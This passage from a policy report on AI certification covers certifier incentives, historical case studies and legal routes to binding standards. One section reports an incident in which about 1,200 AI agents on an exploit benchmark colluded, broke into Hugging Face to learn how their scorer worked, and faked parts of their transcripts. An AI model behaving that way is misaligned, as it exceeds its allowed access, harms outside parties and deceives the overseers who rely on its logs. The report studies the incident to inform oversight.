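- **Choice and payment.** A regulator or other independent body assigns the certifier and pays it from a common fund. The fee is fixed in advance and covers the full cost of the test.
- **Back-checks.** A second laboratory repeats a random share of the tests without notice, and the results affect the first certifier's pay or licence. Gujarat's 20 percent is a reasonable starting point.
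- **Little discretion.** The standard fixes as much of the test as possible, so that a certifier has few ways to do a client a favour.
- **Evidence before approval.** The scheme verifies test results before it grants a certificate, and occasionally submits a faulty product to see whether anyone notices.
- **Graduated penalties.** Moderate failures have consequences as well as extreme ones.

The first two have the strongest support, but only as parts of a package. Support for the others comes from non-randomised comparisons or a handful of undercover applications.

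Developers will probably resist the first rule most, and a legislature might keep the back-checks but still let developers choose their certifiers. New York's car inspections resemble that compromise. Drivers choose the station and officials check every station at least once a year, yet stations with more competitors nearby still pass more cars. If legislators leave the choice to developers, they will need much more frequent checks than New York's and a test that is much harder to manipulate.

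## Case histories: certification that worked and certification that failed

The Gujarat experiment was too short to show how a private standard gains the force of law, or what happens to a certifier after a certified product kills people. Only case histories cover those questions, and they are weaker evidence. They can show how one scheme worked or failed, but not how often similar schemes do, because historians mostly write about dramatic successes and failures. They also lack a comparison group to show what would have happened without the scheme.

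### Fire insurers and Underwriters Laboratories

At the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, miles of electrical wiring ran through buildings clad in jute and plaster, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover them. They brought in William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring, and wrote the policies partly because of his work. The next year he opened a testing laboratory with $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In his first official test, he confirmed that an asbestos paper was fireproof but rejected the claim that it was non-absorbent.

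Insurers used the results of these tests to judge risks, which gave manufacturers a reason to submit their products long before any law did. The National Fire Protection Association built the laboratory's findings into its codes, and local codes later required equipment that a recognised laboratory had listed. Certification became compulsory in practice for many products, though the certifier was still a private body.

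Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, describes the company's early certification process. Manufacturers paid whether or not their product passed, and only about half did. From 1906, products that passed could carry a label. Inspectors visited the factory, and the laboratory retested products at least once a year. Councils of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, had to approve the engineers' findings. By 1923 the laboratory was issuing 50 million labels a month, as many as in the whole of 1915.

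The insurers wanted a strict certifier because they paid for the fires, whereas Gujarat's factories wanted a lenient one. But in 1917 Underwriters Laboratories separated its finances from the insurers and came to depend on manufacturers' fees, which should have tempted it to be lenient. Perhaps it stayed strict because manufacturers had few other laboratories to go to, or because insurers still sat on the councils and saw the claims when a product failed. We can't tell these explanations apart from a single case. Companies that now insure AI products could put similar pressure on certifiers, but only over harms that lead to claims.

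Fire insurers' claims would not have revealed the harm asbestos caused. *Engineering Progress* acknowledges that Underwriters Laboratories and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools, and that it later proved deadly to people who inhaled it, but argues that it also saved many lives from fire. Both can be true, since the test concerned fire, and lung disease appears decades later. A companion chatbot could likewise pass every test about suicide while slowly drawing its users away from their friends, and nobody would file a claim.

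### The boiler code

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people and injuring 555, according to the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, whose figures appeared in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* gives 159 explosions for the same year, so the count is uncertain.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) wrote the boiler code that most of the United States now uses. The disaster that did most to bring it about was a boiler explosion in March 1905 that levelled a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts wrote boiler rules soon afterwards. Other states began to write different ones, which made it hard to sell the same boiler across state lines. ASME started work on a common code in 1911 and published it in 1915.

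ASME's boiler code is binding because legislatures have made it law. ASME reports that 49 of the 50 states have adopted sections of it, and that more than 800 volunteer engineers at any one time keep it up to date. An inspector who works for a state or an insurer checks each boiler during construction, and the manufacturer needs that inspector's signature before it can stamp the boiler as compliant.

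Annual deaths have fallen to about a twentieth of their 1880 level, in a population more than five times as large. Boiler and pressure-vessel accidents killed 127 people in the ten years to about 2001, or just under 13 a year, according to ACHR News. The two figures come from different series, however. The later one includes pressure vessels as well as boilers, and the National Board's *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) notes that inspectors adopted a new report form in the early 1990s to make the data more accurate and consistent.

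A bigger problem is that boilers might have become safer without the code. Steamboat boilers did so before there was effective regulation. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated explosions per million person-miles on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860. The rate averaged about 0.045 in the first five years and 0.008 in 1848–52, a fall of more than 80 percent. They do not attribute the fall to the weak safety law Congress passed in 1838, and Congress did not pass a stronger one until 1852.

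Better equipment explains some of the early improvement. Steamboats kept their fires burning at the dock, but the pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. A separate pump, called the doctor, solved this problem and was widely used before 1852. Engineers also learned from experiments the Treasury funded in the 1830s, but slowly, because the separate printing of the full report ran to only 500 copies.

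The 1852 law seems to have helped. The explosion rate fell by 72 percent the following year, and in 1856–60 it averaged less than a quarter of its 1848–52 level. Langlois and colleagues accept that the law had a dramatic initial effect but suggest that government research may have done more for safety than the rules did. Their paper is a first draft and covers riverboats rather than factories, so it is a reason for caution about the boiler code's record but does not measure it.

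An AI certification scheme could easily get credit for an existing trend in the same way. If developers were already reducing the rate of harmful replies before certification began, the rate would keep falling afterwards even if certification had no effect. To find out whether certification works, a government should measure the rate for a year or two before the scheme starts, then introduce certification for some kinds of product before others.

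### A standard turned against a competitor

Once states had written the boiler code into law, a company could hurt a rival by persuading customers that the rival's product violated the code. McDonnell & Miller dominated the American market for low-water fuel cut-offs, which shut down a boiler before it runs dry. In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small competitor, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller. Hydrolevel's cut-off had a time delay.

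A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for Hartford Steam Boiler, and planned a letter asking ASME about cut-offs with a time delay. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the answer. The reply, sent on ASME's letterhead, suggested that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

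Hydrolevel sued. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority, even though ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority reasoned that standards bodies were best placed to prevent such abuse, and that liability would give them a reason to do so. The ruling came far too late to save Hydrolevel, which had already sold its assets for salvage.

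The code was sound, and the abuse came from one unofficial interpretation of it. The involvement of an insurer's employee did not protect Hydrolevel. AI standards will also need many interpretations. Somebody will have to decide, for example, whether a chatbot that stores summaries of earlier conversations counts as having a "memory". The people best qualified to answer will often work for large developers. A standards body could reduce the risk of abuse by publishing each question with its answer, naming who asked and who answered, and barring members from ruling on their competitors' products.

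### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

European law required breast implants to carry a CE mark. A manufacturer could get one by having a private certifier, which the law calls a notified body, review its quality system and design documents. The EU's AI Act uses the same term. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland in 1997. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never tested the implants or looked at PIP's business records.

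For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel described in its documents. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV. French regulators discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women had the implants. A French court later sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

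Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the directive then in force did not generally require certifiers to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only when they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left national law to decide whether patients could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that year. In 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV negligent in a case brought by other women.

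The court's rule is hard to apply to fraud, because a certifier that announces its visits and reads only the documents it is given will seldom find grounds for suspicion. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 closed much of this gap by requiring certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples of the devices.

A chatbot company could commit the same fraud more easily than PIP did. It could submit one model for testing and sell access to a cheaper one, or use a cautious system prompt only for the certifier's account. An auditor might review the company's procedures for updating models, find them excellent, and still miss the switch. Tests through ordinary customer accounts would be more likely to expose it, as would billing records, which show which model the company was paying to run.

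### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation has the kind of binding approval that Amodei wants for frontier AI, since the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner before anyone may sell it. But the agency has long relied on manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, engineers paid and managed by Boeing reviewed the company's designs on the FAA's behalf.

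The Boeing 737 MAX had a new system, MCAS, that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high, and it relied on only one sensor at a time. During development Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The agency certified the aircraft in 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

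The House transportation committee found that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about problems and not reported them to the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing chose and paid these representatives and could promote them, so their relationship with the company was closer than the one between Gujarat's factories and their auditors.

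The FAA was also slow to act after the first crash. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. A regulator has reasons to wait when it has approved a product itself and acting against it would cost a major domestic company billions. The same reluctance could affect a government that had approved a frontier model.

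In 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf, and created penalties for managers who interfere with their work. The MAX shows the danger of relying on a developer's staff to report a late change that makes a system more powerful. It does not show that delegation usually fails, because the case was chosen for its outcome and the FAA had delegated for decades while flying became extremely safe.

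### The Hugging Face investigation

After an air crash, government investigators take charge of the evidence and can compel witnesses to testify. No one had comparable powers in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI chose to let three outside researchers investigate, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Their work is the closest AI has come to an independent accident investigation, although they were not certifying anything and had no standard for what to examine.

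The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to trick the program that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked.

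The agents had already worked out how to calculate the hidden codes. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they tried to falsify the record. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results, all from small and obvious experiments. Certifiers of AI agents will depend on logs like these, and should collect them through a system that the agents cannot access.

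The researchers had limited access. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It also limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded similar behaviour during training since May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. They could not query the main model involved, and had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

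By the end of the second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them a much larger set that raised coverage to more than 90 percent. They discovered only then that agents had successfully faked parts of the record. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the data, but if it had stopped after two visits, the public report would have missed one of its most important findings.

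A headline reposted on the California State Senate's page *California is deciding who may verify AI, and one investigation already cost* put the cost of the investigation at $400,000 in tokens. Wijk and colleagues give the same figure, but only as a rough estimate of the free API credits they used to run OpenAI's models. They took no money from the company. Unlike an auditor's fee, the credits could not be kept as profit.

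The investigation still depended on OpenAI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to use AI agents to read them. OpenAI supplied the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and limited how fast they could use it, though it eventually raised the limit tenfold. The same model had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the incident. It often accepted the attackers' account of their own behaviour, and Wijk called it "very credulous", according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The researchers could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

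A common fund for certifiers would therefore have to cover computing as well as salaries. Three people used about $400,000 of computing in six days, which few nonprofits could afford for every investigation. Certifiers should also check a sample of the analysis with a model from a different developer. Sending confidential transcripts to a competitor's servers would create a confidentiality problem, but certifiers could avoid it by running an open model on their own computers.

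**Who controlled the report.** OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. The researchers could describe the terms of their access, and they stated that their report disclosed any other removal important to their conclusions. These terms were better than those for METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), which needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before publication.

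The researchers also acknowledged that METR depends on good relations with developers, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some judgement calls during drafting but not their main conclusions. The report is not a whitewash, but losing access to OpenAI would hurt an evaluator more than losing one customer hurts a garage that fails a car, because there are few such companies for it to study.

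Their task did not include finding out how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had called for investigations that cover both and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI wrote its own technical report and decided on the fixes. In November California sued the company, alleging that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control.

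That month, OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may receive source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. But the terms vary. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees Apollo can interview. Transluce sees only what OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but these restrictions come from the published announcements.

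Some limits on what companies share with assessors are reasonable, because leaked source code and security details can do harm. But the company being assessed decides what is too sensitive to share. A law could give accredited assessors a right to specified records and let a regulator or judge settle disputes about the rest.

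## Legal analysis: the routes by which a voluntary standard becomes binding

ASME's boiler code was voluntary until states wrote it into law. A legislature could do the same with a standard for AI behaviour, but companies can also face consequences for ignoring a standard that no legislature has adopted. The table lists seven routes, starting with the one that makes it hardest for a company to stay in business without meeting the standard. The last column applies each route to the standards for generative AI products that England's Department for Education publishes for schools.

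| Route | Trigger | Who enforces | Penalty | England's school AI standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Offering the product | Licensing regulator | No sale, fines, recall | No approval needed |
| Statute that names the standard | Selling a product that fails it | Regulator or prosecutor | Fine or order to stop | No statute names them |
| Purchasing condition | Bidding or billing | Public buyer, rival bidders | Lost contract, damages | Available to any public buyer |
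| Contract | Breaking a promise | The other party | Refund, damages, termination | Bind a supplier that agrees to them |
| Safe harbour | A lawsuit or investigation | Court or regulator | Loss of legal protection | None |
| Reasonable care | An injury | Injured person, through a court | Damages | Usable as evidence |
| Law against false claims | An untrue claim of certification | Consumer agency, customers, competitors | Order, fine, refund | Cover a supplier's false claim to meet them |

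This order is approximate. A company may care more about losing its largest customer than about a small statutory fine.

### How each route works

Requiring approval before sale puts the burden of proof on the company. Selling without approval is an offence in itself, so the regulator doesn't have to show that the product is unsafe or that it hurt anyone. Under a statute that only names a standard, the company can sell first, and the regulator has to find and prove any violation. For example, an agency might open an account with a chatbot, run the named test and sue the company if the chatbot failed.

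Such cases would be hard to win with the zero-failure test described earlier, because a good chatbot that failed it would probably pass if the company's lawyers hired a second laboratory to repeat the test.

A public body can make a standard a condition of its contracts, even if no law requires anyone else to meet it. It can reject bids that fall short, and a losing bidder may be able to challenge the award if the winner didn't qualify. In the United States, a contractor that lies about meeting a condition also risks liability under the False Claims Act, provided the condition mattered to the government's decision to pay. A contractor found liable owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees can bring these cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so an employee who knows that a supplier swapped in a cheaper model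 has a good reason to report it.

Private buyers and insurers can make a standard binding by writing it into their contracts. A hospital could require that its appointment chatbot pass a named test after every update, and demand its money back if the supplier skipped a test. But usually only the parties can enforce a contract, so a patient misled by the chatbot could not sue for breach of contract unless the contract gave patients that right.

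A safe harbour gives legal protection to companies that follow a standard and leaves the others exposed to ordinary liability. Under the American children's privacy rule, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves private programmes and treats a company that follows one as complying with the rule. Ohio gives a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach. If companies rarely lose such lawsuits, they have little reason to seek the protection.

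Standards can also matter in court when nobody has adopted them. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. An expert witness can show the jury a published standard and explain how the product failed to meet it. The company can use the same standard to argue that it was careful. Neither argument settles the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most of the industry didn't supply them either. A chatbot developer could likewise lose even if its competitors' products behaved just as badly.

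Violating a safety statute has more legal effect than violating a voluntary standard. In most American states it establishes negligence, or comes close, if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury. The claimant still has to prove causation, which may be difficult when a suicidal user had many other troubles. A court also acts only after somebody is hurt, often years later.

Standards bodies and certifiers can also be sued. In 1996 New Jersey's supreme court upheld a negligence verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, whose standards did not include a screening test that might have prevented a patient from receiving HIV-infected blood. In 1969 a California appeal court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal. These cases give certifiers another reason to be careful, but also a reason to certify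 only narrow claims.

### When the certifier makes the false claim

American consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims in trade, including claims about certification. TRUSTe, the privacy certifier whose clients Edelman studied, is an example of how this law can apply to a voluntary certificate.

The FTC alleged that TRUSTe, which had promised to recertify its clients every year, failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying websites whose privacy policies called it a non-profit, using wording that TRUSTe had once required. In the FTC's view, this gave the websites the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive their visitors.

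The commissioners approved a final settlement by five votes to none, according to the FTC (2015). It barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to pay $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed recertification. TRUSTe also had to file a sworn statement every year for ten years, detailing its criteria and the number of new seals, the law firm Hunton reported. The order placed no obligations on companies that held the certificates, Inside Privacy noted.

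The FTC's case was about broken promises, not whether the certified websites protected privacy, so a certifier that promised and did very little could have avoided it. To make this route useful for AI, a standard should require certifiers to state publicly what they test, how often, and on which version, because a regulator can then check each statement.

### England's standards for AI in schools

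The Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards, updated in January 2026, are unusually specific about behaviour. They cover manipulation, mental health, emotional and social development, and cognitive development, as well as more familiar subjects such as filtering and data protection. Several of the requirements would make good tests:

- A tutoring product should show a full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". A tester could send 1,000 homework questions with no attempt and count the full solutions, then repeat the questions with nonsense typed in as the attempt.
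- Products should not flatter users, for example by replying "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" A tester could submit matched pairs of good and bad plans, and check whether the product praises both.
- A product should detect mentions of suicide, direct the pupil to human help and alert the school's safeguarding lead. A tester could set up a dummy school and see whether the alert arrives, which a test of the model alone would miss.

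The department does not set a pass mark for any of these. Other requirements, such as making "every effort" to prevent cognitive deskilling, are harder to test. Replies to a distressed pupil should be supportive but "non-validating", and it isn't clear whether a sympathetic reply that passes one of the companion-chatbot tests would meet that requirement. *Call for Submissions*, from the department and the University of Oxford, invites people to submit imagined scenarios that illustrate what the standards mean in practice. Those scenarios could become the start of a test set, but a supplier can't yet know exactly what would meet the standards.

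The standards are officially "Guidance". They describe what products "should meet to be considered safe for users in educational settings", and most of the requirements follow the words "we expect". Some summaries use "must", but the standards set no penalty for a product that does not meet them.

Two official statements describe the standards in stronger terms, but neither creates a legal duty for suppliers. A week after the update, the education minister Olivia Bailey (2026) called them safeguards that AI developers "must meet" in *Schools*, a written answer to Parliament. The Department for Education (2025) tells school staff in its training materials to "always follow" them.

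Some of the standards restate duties that suppliers already have. The sections on filtering, privacy and governance each list relevant laws, such as the Online Safety Act and data protection law. The four sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation are the closest to behavioural safety, but they list no laws and so have the least legal backing.

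### What would bind schools and suppliers

Schools are a little closer to being bound than suppliers are. They "must have regard to" the national safeguarding guidance, reproduced in the Department for Education's *KCSIE 2026* (2026). In English law, this means a school has to consider the guidance and needs a good reason to depart from it. But the guidance leaves the choice of filtering system to each school and mentions the AI standards only as a resource, under their old name of "expectations". A school that bought an AI tutor that flatters pupils would therefore not automatically have breached its duty.

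The department could change this by adding a sentence to the guidance that advises schools to use only products that meet a named edition of the standards. It has already strengthened its filtering rules in a similar way. The online-safety charity SWGfL explains in *Keeping Children Safe in Education 2026* (2026) that the department previously encouraged annual filtering reviews through separate standards, but the 2026 guidance itself now includes them. SWGfL calls the review a requirement, although the guidance uses "should". The department could also write the AI standards into its funding agreements with academies, the state schools it funds directly by contract.

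None of this would bind suppliers, though they would lose sales if schools stopped buying products that failed. A school can bind its supplier today by putting the standards in the contract. If a supplier falsely claims to meet them, the school may be able to cancel the contract or recover damages for misrepresentation. Consumer law gives stronger protection to parents who buy the same product for use at home, since the British competition authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

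The Department for Education could also use its purchasing power. *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* describes the department's request for bids to develop tutors that could eventually support 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. Up to eight companies would begin testing in schools. Suppliers could be willing to meet a demanding standard to win a contract of that size, even if no legislation required it.

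In November 2026 the Department for Education proposed running a certification scheme for educational technology. *Ed tech certification scheme* (Lucas, 2026) reports that participation could become a legal requirement if too few companies joined voluntarily. Companies would have to design products to "minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm to children" (Tes, *DfE sets out edtech safety standards*, 2026). The department would need to define that requirement in more detail before a chatbot could be tested against it, and its existing standards are the obvious starting point.

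A government-run scheme would stop suppliers from seeking out a lenient certifier. But the department wants AI tutors to succeed, so it might hesitate as the FAA did over the 737 MAX. It could also come to rely on checking paperwork. The EDDS Institute told Parliament that existing certification in this field relies heavily on vendors' documents, with little independent verification of how systems behave.

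To bind every supplier, Parliament would probably have to pass an Act, or ministers would have to make regulations under an existing one. The law would need to forbid supplying schools with uncertified products, name an edition of the standards that includes pass marks, and give somebody the power to investigate and fine. Changing "should" to "must" in the current document would do none of these things.

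### Who may write and enforce the rule

The strongest routes face the most legal objections because they use the state's power to compel. These objections are most developed in the United States, where constitutions limit how much power a legislature can delegate.

Pennsylvania ran into this limit with a private measurement standard. Its 1996 workers' compensation law required doctors to rate injuries by the "most recent" edition of an American Medical Association guide, then in its fourth edition. The association had published a sixth by the time a doctor examined Mary Ann Protz, who had hurt her knee at work. The doctor rated her 10 percent impaired, below the 50 percent she needed to keep her total-disability status. In 2017 the state's supreme court struck the provision down because it let a private body change the law by publishing a new edition. The legislature then passed a new law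 that named the sixth edition and lowered the threshold to 35 percent.

A state that required chatbots to pass "the latest version" of a benchmark would be open to the same challenge. Naming a version might not be enough for AILuminate, because its middle grades depend on how reference models perform. The law would also have to specify a fixed reference.

Federal courts look mainly at who has the final say. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their rivals. Four years later it accepted a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve or change them. In 2025 it upheld a telephone subsidy that a private company helps run, partly because the company remained subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission.

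Enforcement by a private body is more doubtful. Congress put a private authority in charge of safety in horse racing, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had too little power over the authority's rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to rewrite those rules. The Fifth Circuit accepted the amended rule-making process but still objected to the authority's power to investigate and punish, while two other appeals courts upheld both the rule-making and the enforcement powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court sent the dispute back to the lower courts to reconsider.

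The safest design for AI lets private bodies draft standards and run tests, while a public agency adopts the standards, can change them, and decides on penalties. Certifiers could still refuse a certificate, as long as the company could appeal to the agency.

An agency that adopts a standard normally has to publish its proposal, invite comments and respond to them. If it skips this procedure, it can lose in court. After its creation, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration quickly adopted many private standards under a temporary exemption from this procedure. It changed "should" to "shall" in one of them, and in 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the stricter wording because the exemption covered only the private standard as originally written. An American agency that adopted England's school standards could face a similar argument about every provision worded as "we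 expect".

The procedure also makes standards slow to update. A federal rule that refers to a private standard covers only the edition the agency approved, and some workplace rules still referred to editions from the 1950s and 1960s half a century later. AI standards would go out of date much faster.

### Whether everyone can read it

People should be able to read the law without paying for it, but standards bodies often fund their work by selling copies. Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two north Texas towns online, and the private body that had written the codes objected. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that once the towns had enacted the codes, anyone could copy them as the towns' law.

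In a later case, three standards bodies sued the nonprofit Public.Resource.Org for posting hundreds of standards that government rules referred to. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that posting them for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright, but it did not decide whether standards lose their copyright when they become law. A government can avoid this dispute by paying for the standard to be written and publishing it free of charge.

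If the test prompts are secret, a company can fairly object to a law that punishes it for failing questions it has never seen. The best answer is probably to publish the definitions, scoring rules and pass mark as the law, and to treat the individual prompts as evidence of whether a product complies, like the questions in a driving theory test.

An accused developer would still need a way to challenge a faulty test question. In a 1979 labour dispute over an aptitude test, the Supreme Court held that an employer didn't have to give the test questions directly to a union, because the employer was willing to show them to a psychologist the union chose. A court or agency could similarly let an independent expert inspect the questions on the developer's behalf.

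### Competitors who vote on the standard

*ASME v. Hydrolevel* made a standards body liable for abuse by its volunteers. Companies can also break competition law by packing the vote on a standard. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was about to allow plastic conduit in its electrical code. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 new members to vote against it, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could not escape liability by claiming they were only lobbying for a model law.

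Large AI developers could easily outnumber everyone else at a meeting about chatbot standards. A standards body can limit each company to one vote, reserve seats for users and independent researchers, and publish the reasons for its decisions. Congress has reduced the potential damages for standards bodies that register their activities with the government, but not for the companies that take part.

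A state licensing board with industry members can still be sued under federal competition law. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed such a suit against North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, for driving cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. The board lacked immunity because no disinterested state official actively supervised it. An AI commission with members from developers or certifiers would also need such supervision.

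### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

A developer might argue that a compulsory behavioural standard violates its right to free speech, or its users' right to receive information. American courts have not settled whether AI output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida refused to accept Character.AI's argument that it does, but she did not rule it out permanently.

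If courts protect AI output as speech, legislators will need good evidence of harm to restrict it. In 2008 a federal appeals court blocked a Minnesota law that would have fined people under 17 for buying or renting video games that the industry's own board had rated Mature or Adults Only. The rating was a sensible guide for parents, but the state could not prove that violent games harmed children. A law that turned a private safety grade for chatbots into a ban could face the same objection.

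A standard's wording may also affect whether a law that enforces it survives in court. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a former nurse who had urged strangers online to kill themselves. It struck down the state's ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it, even when the assistance consisted only of words. AILuminate treats enabling, encouraging and endorsing self-harm alike. A court might uphold a law against enabling self-harm but reject one against encouraging or endorsing it, although it could well allow stricter rules for a product sold to children than for a person's own speech.

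A state that copied England's school standards would therefore find it easier to defend the time limits and teacher alerts, which do not depend on the ideas the product expresses, than the rules against flattery or the words "I think", which apply directly to what it writes. A public school has much more freedom when it chooses a tutor for its own lessons, and a private certifier can set whatever rules it likes, because the First Amendment restrains only the government. The Constitution does not protect false claims about a certificate.

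### What a binding standard needs besides a good test

A scientifically sound test can still be unusable in law. The statute or rule needs five further things.

A binding standard first needs a fixed version. A developer must know which definitions, grading model and pass mark applied on the day of an alleged violation, and a court must be able to reconstruct them. If the grading model runs on another company's servers and that company retires it, nobody can repeat the original test. The certifier should therefore keep a copy of the model that it controls.

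The law must also define its scope, including who is responsible when several companies contribute to one product. England's school standards make the supplier that deals directly with schools responsible for assuring that products comply, even with requirements that a company further up the supply chain must meet. That gives the school one company to hold to account, but a small supplier may have no way to inspect the model it rents. A statute could require the model's developer to provide the necessary evidence.

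A company whose product fails certification needs to be able to appeal to someone other than the certifier that failed it. If the appeal is a new test, its results should be added to the old ones, so that a dangerous product can't pass by getting lucky the second time. The law should also settle whether the product can stay on sale during the appeal. A homework tutor that gives away answers probably should be allowed to, but one that endorses suicide should not.

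The standard needs an enforcer with a budget for testing and a duty to publish its findings. The FTC announced its case against TRUSTe in November 2014, eight years after the earliest missed recertification, and a chatbot would have gone through dozens of versions in that time.

Finally, the law needs a way to revise the standard without giving a private body the power to rewrite it. An agency could review each new edition on a fixed timetable and give companies a set period to adapt. Ohio's cybersecurity law gives businesses a year to adapt after a framework changes, which would be too long for a hazard like the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Certifiers could test for a new hazard and publish the results immediately, though failing would carry no penalty until the agency adopted the test.

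## United States statutes and bills: who may certify and with what effect

American legislators have written more rules about certifiers than about the behaviour certifiers would test. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI systems, Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor, and a bill in Congress would license private bodies to judge catastrophic risk. None of these measures includes a behavioural test with a pass mark.

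### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 originally resembled Dean Ball's plan, in which a certificate protects a developer from lawsuits. In the first version that dealt with AI, the state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product later injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have raised the certificate as an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the claimant has proved their case. The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and a later version removed the presumption too.

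Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of the bill on 9 September 2026. It makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The bill's author had agreed to that wording in July, along with other amendments listed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis.

Suppose a certified companion chatbot tells a suicidal user that his plan is reasonable, and his family sues. Under the first version, the developer could have won by showing that the chatbot was certified at the time. Under the second, the certificate would have put the family at a disadvantage, but they could have overcome it with evidence such as staff emails warning that the latest update agreed with despairing users. Under the signed law, the jury can consider both the audit and the emails and decide for itself.

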